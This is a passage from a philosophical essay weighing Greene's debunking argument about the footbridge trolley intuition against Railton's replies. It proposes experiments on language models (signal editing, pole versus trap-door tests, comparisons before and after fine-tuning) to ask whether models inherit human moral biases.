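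| Case | Personal force on the victim | Harm as a means | Students who approved | Would trust a friend less for doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 78% |
| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 20% |
| Beckon | No | Yes | 42% | 79% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 90% | Not reported |
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 18% |
| Wave | No | No | 87% | 13% |

Most students objected to beckoning, which involves no personal force, but approved of the push in Bus, which does. This suggests that personal force isn't the whole explanation. Harm as a means doesn't explain the answers either, because 90% approved of diverting the trolley in Loop, which involves harm as a means.

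Railton suggests that people also consider what sort of person could do such a thing. Luring a trusting man to his death seems callous, even if it saves five people. Although 41% of the students thought they should push the man off the footbridge, none said they would trust a friend more for doing so. Railton also cites studies in which people who were more willing to push scored higher on measures of psychopathy.

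A model's signal might therefore be high for Footbridge and Beckon but low for Loop and Bus. It would then be tracking something closer to callousness than to either of the two features Greene's team tested. Callousness is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than the use of one's muscles, but it might not be a good guide to whether the act is wrong, because a callous person and a kind one can do the same thing for different reasons.

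Greene has a reply even if the signal responds to harm used as a means. He thinks the system that makes violence feel bad doesn't register side effects. If he is right, people treat the side-track death more leniently because their alarm doesn't respond to it, and this would be a poor reason to think that side effects matter less. He would still need a moral premise, because a process can overlook side effects whether or not they matter as much as intended harms. The premise could be that a death counts equally whether it is intended or a side effect, which many people would find plausible.

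An experimenter could test the psychological half of this reply in a model by finding the components that produce the alarm and checking whether they receive information about the death on the side track. If they receive it but respond weakly, the model isn't blind to the side effect, and Greene's explanation fails for that model. If they don't receive it, his explanation becomes more plausible.

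### Whether a model can inherit a human defect

A model without an alarm might still have learned its verdict from people who have one. It could then reproduce the influence of personal force on their verdicts, including any mistake that results, without reproducing the feeling behind it.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares predicting moral verdicts with predicting people's answers to maths questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would still be poor at maths, because it would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The comparison works well for the footbridge dilemma, except that the dilemma has no accepted correct answer by which to identify mistakes.

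The inheritance argument depends on two empirical claims: that personal force influenced the verdicts in the training text, and that the model picked up that influence. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the text also contains arguments, corrections and criticism, including Greene's own papers. Comparing the model's verdicts on the pole and trap-door versions tests the second claim directly. A model that objects equally to both hasn't inherited the defect Greene describes, even if it learned its objection from people, while one that objects more to the pole version has the defect, whether or not it has an alarm-like signal.

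The defect might instead come from fine-tuning. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a general chatbot was strongly biased towards inaction and towards one answer over the other in yes-or-no questions. Neither the pretrained version nor one tuned on data from psychology experiments showed these biases. Raimondi and colleagues likewise found that the Knobe effect grew substantially during fine-tuning. An experimenter should therefore run the pole and trap-door test both before and after a model is fine-tuned as a chatbot. If the difference appears only afterwards, the model didn't simply absorb it from human writing.

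A model could learn both the alarm and the verdict from human text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concedes that a model trained on such text may learn how fear, anger, joy and shame relate to one another without having emotions of its own. An alarm signal learned this way could still veto an answer, but it would be less useful as independent evidence about people, since the model might have it partly because people, including psychologists, have written that they have such an alarm.

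For the same reason, a model's agreement with people adds little support to their verdict. If a model learned to object from human objections, treating its verdict as separate evidence would count those objections twice.

### Published debunking arguments about models

Nobody appears to have published a version of Greene's argument aimed at a model's objection to sacrifice. The closest work may be *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), which is about how debunking arguments affect the choice of values for AI systems. Dale and Saad explain debunking with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns they took the pill no longer has a good reason to hold the belief, though it could still be true by coincidence. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as a similar influence on human values. Dale and Saad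 include Greene's argument among those that target only some of these values.

They think that an AI system could inherit mistaken values if its creators respond badly to debunking arguments. Teaching the system to imitate people wouldn't easily solve this. If it imitates people who don't respond well, it won't learn to respond well. If the developers want it to imitate people who do, they have to decide who those people are, and the experts disagree.

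Dale and Saad also expect that some systems could apply debunking arguments to their own values. A system might reason that humans shaped its values, that evolution shaped humans, and that neither process reliably leads to moral truth. They advise developers to err towards systems that change their values too little in response, because a powerful system that wrongly abandoned good values could cause a catastrophe. This advice is about managing risk and doesn't settle whether a model's objection to pushing is correct.

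Their pill is a fair comparison for a model trained to repeat one verdict whatever the reasons for it, but it fits less well for a model whose training rewarded sound arguments on many subjects. Such a model might have reached its verdict through a process at least partly sensitive to reasons, so the critic would have to show that this particular verdict bypassed that process.

Other philosophers and AI researchers raise a related doubt about whether models reason morally at all. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a language model's design doesn't guarantee that it reaches a moral answer through anything like the reasoning the answer appears to express. The paper proposes challenging each step of the model's argument, on the assumption that imitated reasoning should break down when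 questioned. *Discerning What Matters* cites experiments in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

These criticisms apply to utilitarian and deontological verdicts alike, so they don't support Greene's preference for one over the other. A model could arrive at "save the five" by imitation as easily as "do not push".

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines debunking arguments about whether models have minds. According to one, a model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence of consciousness, because training on human descriptions of experience fully explains them. That argument casts doubt on whether there is a mental state behind the words, whereas Greene takes the verdict as given and questions its support. People can ask whether a model's moral verdicts are reliable without settling whether it has beliefs,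 much as they can ask whether a thermometer is accurate.

### Whether training counts as adequate experience

Greene advises relying less on automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, but a model may have read about the footbridge case more often than any person has. Whether this should count as familiarity depends on what makes an intuition well trained, a question Railton and Greene have debated.

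Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, objected to treating moral intuitions as fast, "button-pushing" responses, and drew on research that treats emotion as a flexible learning system. In one of his examples, a defence lawyer senses that she is losing the jury, so she abandons her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling reflects years of experience that she couldn't easily put into words.

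In the 2017 paper, Railton adds a reason to think that the footbridge intuition is more than a habit. Habits fade when they stop producing results, so a person whose cellar light stays broken will eventually stop flipping its switch. Yet philosophers who have thought about trolley problems for years still feel that pushing is worse.

He compares this with a question about self-driving cars. At first, 38% of his students approved of programming a car to swerve into a wall, killing its rider, to avoid five pedestrians. After learning that most of the class had imagined themselves inside the car, 57% approved, and a week later 63% did. Their intuition about the car changed quickly once they considered another point of view, while the footbridge intuition seems more deeply rooted.

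The comparison is suggestive, but an aversion's persistence is weak evidence that it isn't a habit. A person with a broken light gets repeated feedback, whereas philosophers who think about the footbridge never see five people survive because they pushed someone. A habitual aversion would therefore be unlikely to fade.

Greene accepts much of Railton's picture. He once suggested that the reaction to personal harm was innate, but now thinks that learning plays the dominant role. He denies that this makes the reaction trustworthy, because good learning needs both good data and good training. Good data are cases that represent the problems the learner will face later. For example, learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Good training is feedback that matches the values of whoever will judge the results.

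Greene thinks people's intuition about the footbridge dilemma is unreliable because it was learned from ordinary violence, which usually has bad outcomes. The dilemma stipulates that an act of lethal violence will have the best possible outcome, and the intuition is unlikely to handle this reversal.

Railton could reply that the intuition is still a good guide to the character of a person who would push. Greene can accept that, since he says such intuitions may give "the right answers to the wrong questions". This seems to be the best reading of the students' answers. They could be right to distrust someone who pushes the man, but wrong if they infer that pushing him is impermissible. Railton doesn't treat the character of the person who pushes as a decisive reason to let five people die. By the end of one term, 56% of his students thought they should push.

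A language model could meet Greene's first condition better than people do, because its training data may include many footbridge cases with the unusual outcome spelled out. It is less clear that a model meets the second. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next word of a text, and later training may reward answers that human raters or other models prefer. Neither process checks whether objecting to the push is correct, so a model can get extensive practice at reproducing what people say about the footbridge but none at judging the case correctly.

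The verdict could still be right, since the model was trained to agree with the people who wrote the text and rated the answers, and they may have been right about the footbridge. But the amount of training can't establish that they were, because more examples with mistaken feedback would only make the model's mistake more consistent.

Researchers could test how an alarm depends on data by training small models on different sets of invented stories. Pushing people would always lead to harm in one set, and would save lives in 10%, 30% or 50% of the stories in the others. If the alarm weakened as rescues became more common, it would be adjusting to experience as Railton describes. The original strong alarm would then reflect a world in which pushing rarely helps, as Greene suggests. If the alarm stayed equally strong, it would be less flexible than Railton's account implies. The experiment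 would not show whether pushing is right in the rare cases where it does help.

### From models to people

None of the six results could by itself confirm or refute a claim about human brains, because people and models can reach the same verdict in different ways, and a model learned its verdicts partly from people. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models whose judgments resemble people's can still differ from people in the motives they attribute. This difference could matter a great deal if Railton is right that people judge the push partly by what it reveals about the person who does it.

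A single result should change confidence in Greene's account of people only slightly, because a model could pick up the pattern from text whether or not the account is true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the account a 50% chance of being true. They think a model has a 40% chance of having a footbridge-specific alarm if the account is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Finding the alarm should raise their confidence in the account to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or 57%. Finding no alarm should lower it to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.70), or 46%.

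Researchers could learn more by giving people the same pole and trap-door stories, varying the number of lives and how vividly each side is described. If people and the model responded differently, the model's internal mechanism would be a poor guide to theirs. If they responded alike across all these changes, it would be more plausible that they share a kind of mechanism, though the model could still have learned to imitate the whole pattern of human responses.

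Models can also help researchers choose better tests for people. The number of lives should matter less when an alarm is active, but nobody can check this against a known alarm in a human brain. In a model, an experimenter could identify the signal by editing it, then check whether a weaker effect of the number of lives correctly indicates when the signal acts as a veto. A test that failed in models with a known mechanism would be hard to trust in people.

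Comparing patients with ventromedial damage to people without brain damage would be especially useful. Koenigs and colleagues found that these patients accepted more sacrifices in personal dilemmas, which could mean that they had lost either an alarm or a heavy currency-like weight. Researchers could ask both groups about pushing one man to save five, 50 or 5,000 people. As in a model, losing an alarm should make the patients' verdicts more sensitive to the number of lives saved than the other group's, while losing only a weight should not.
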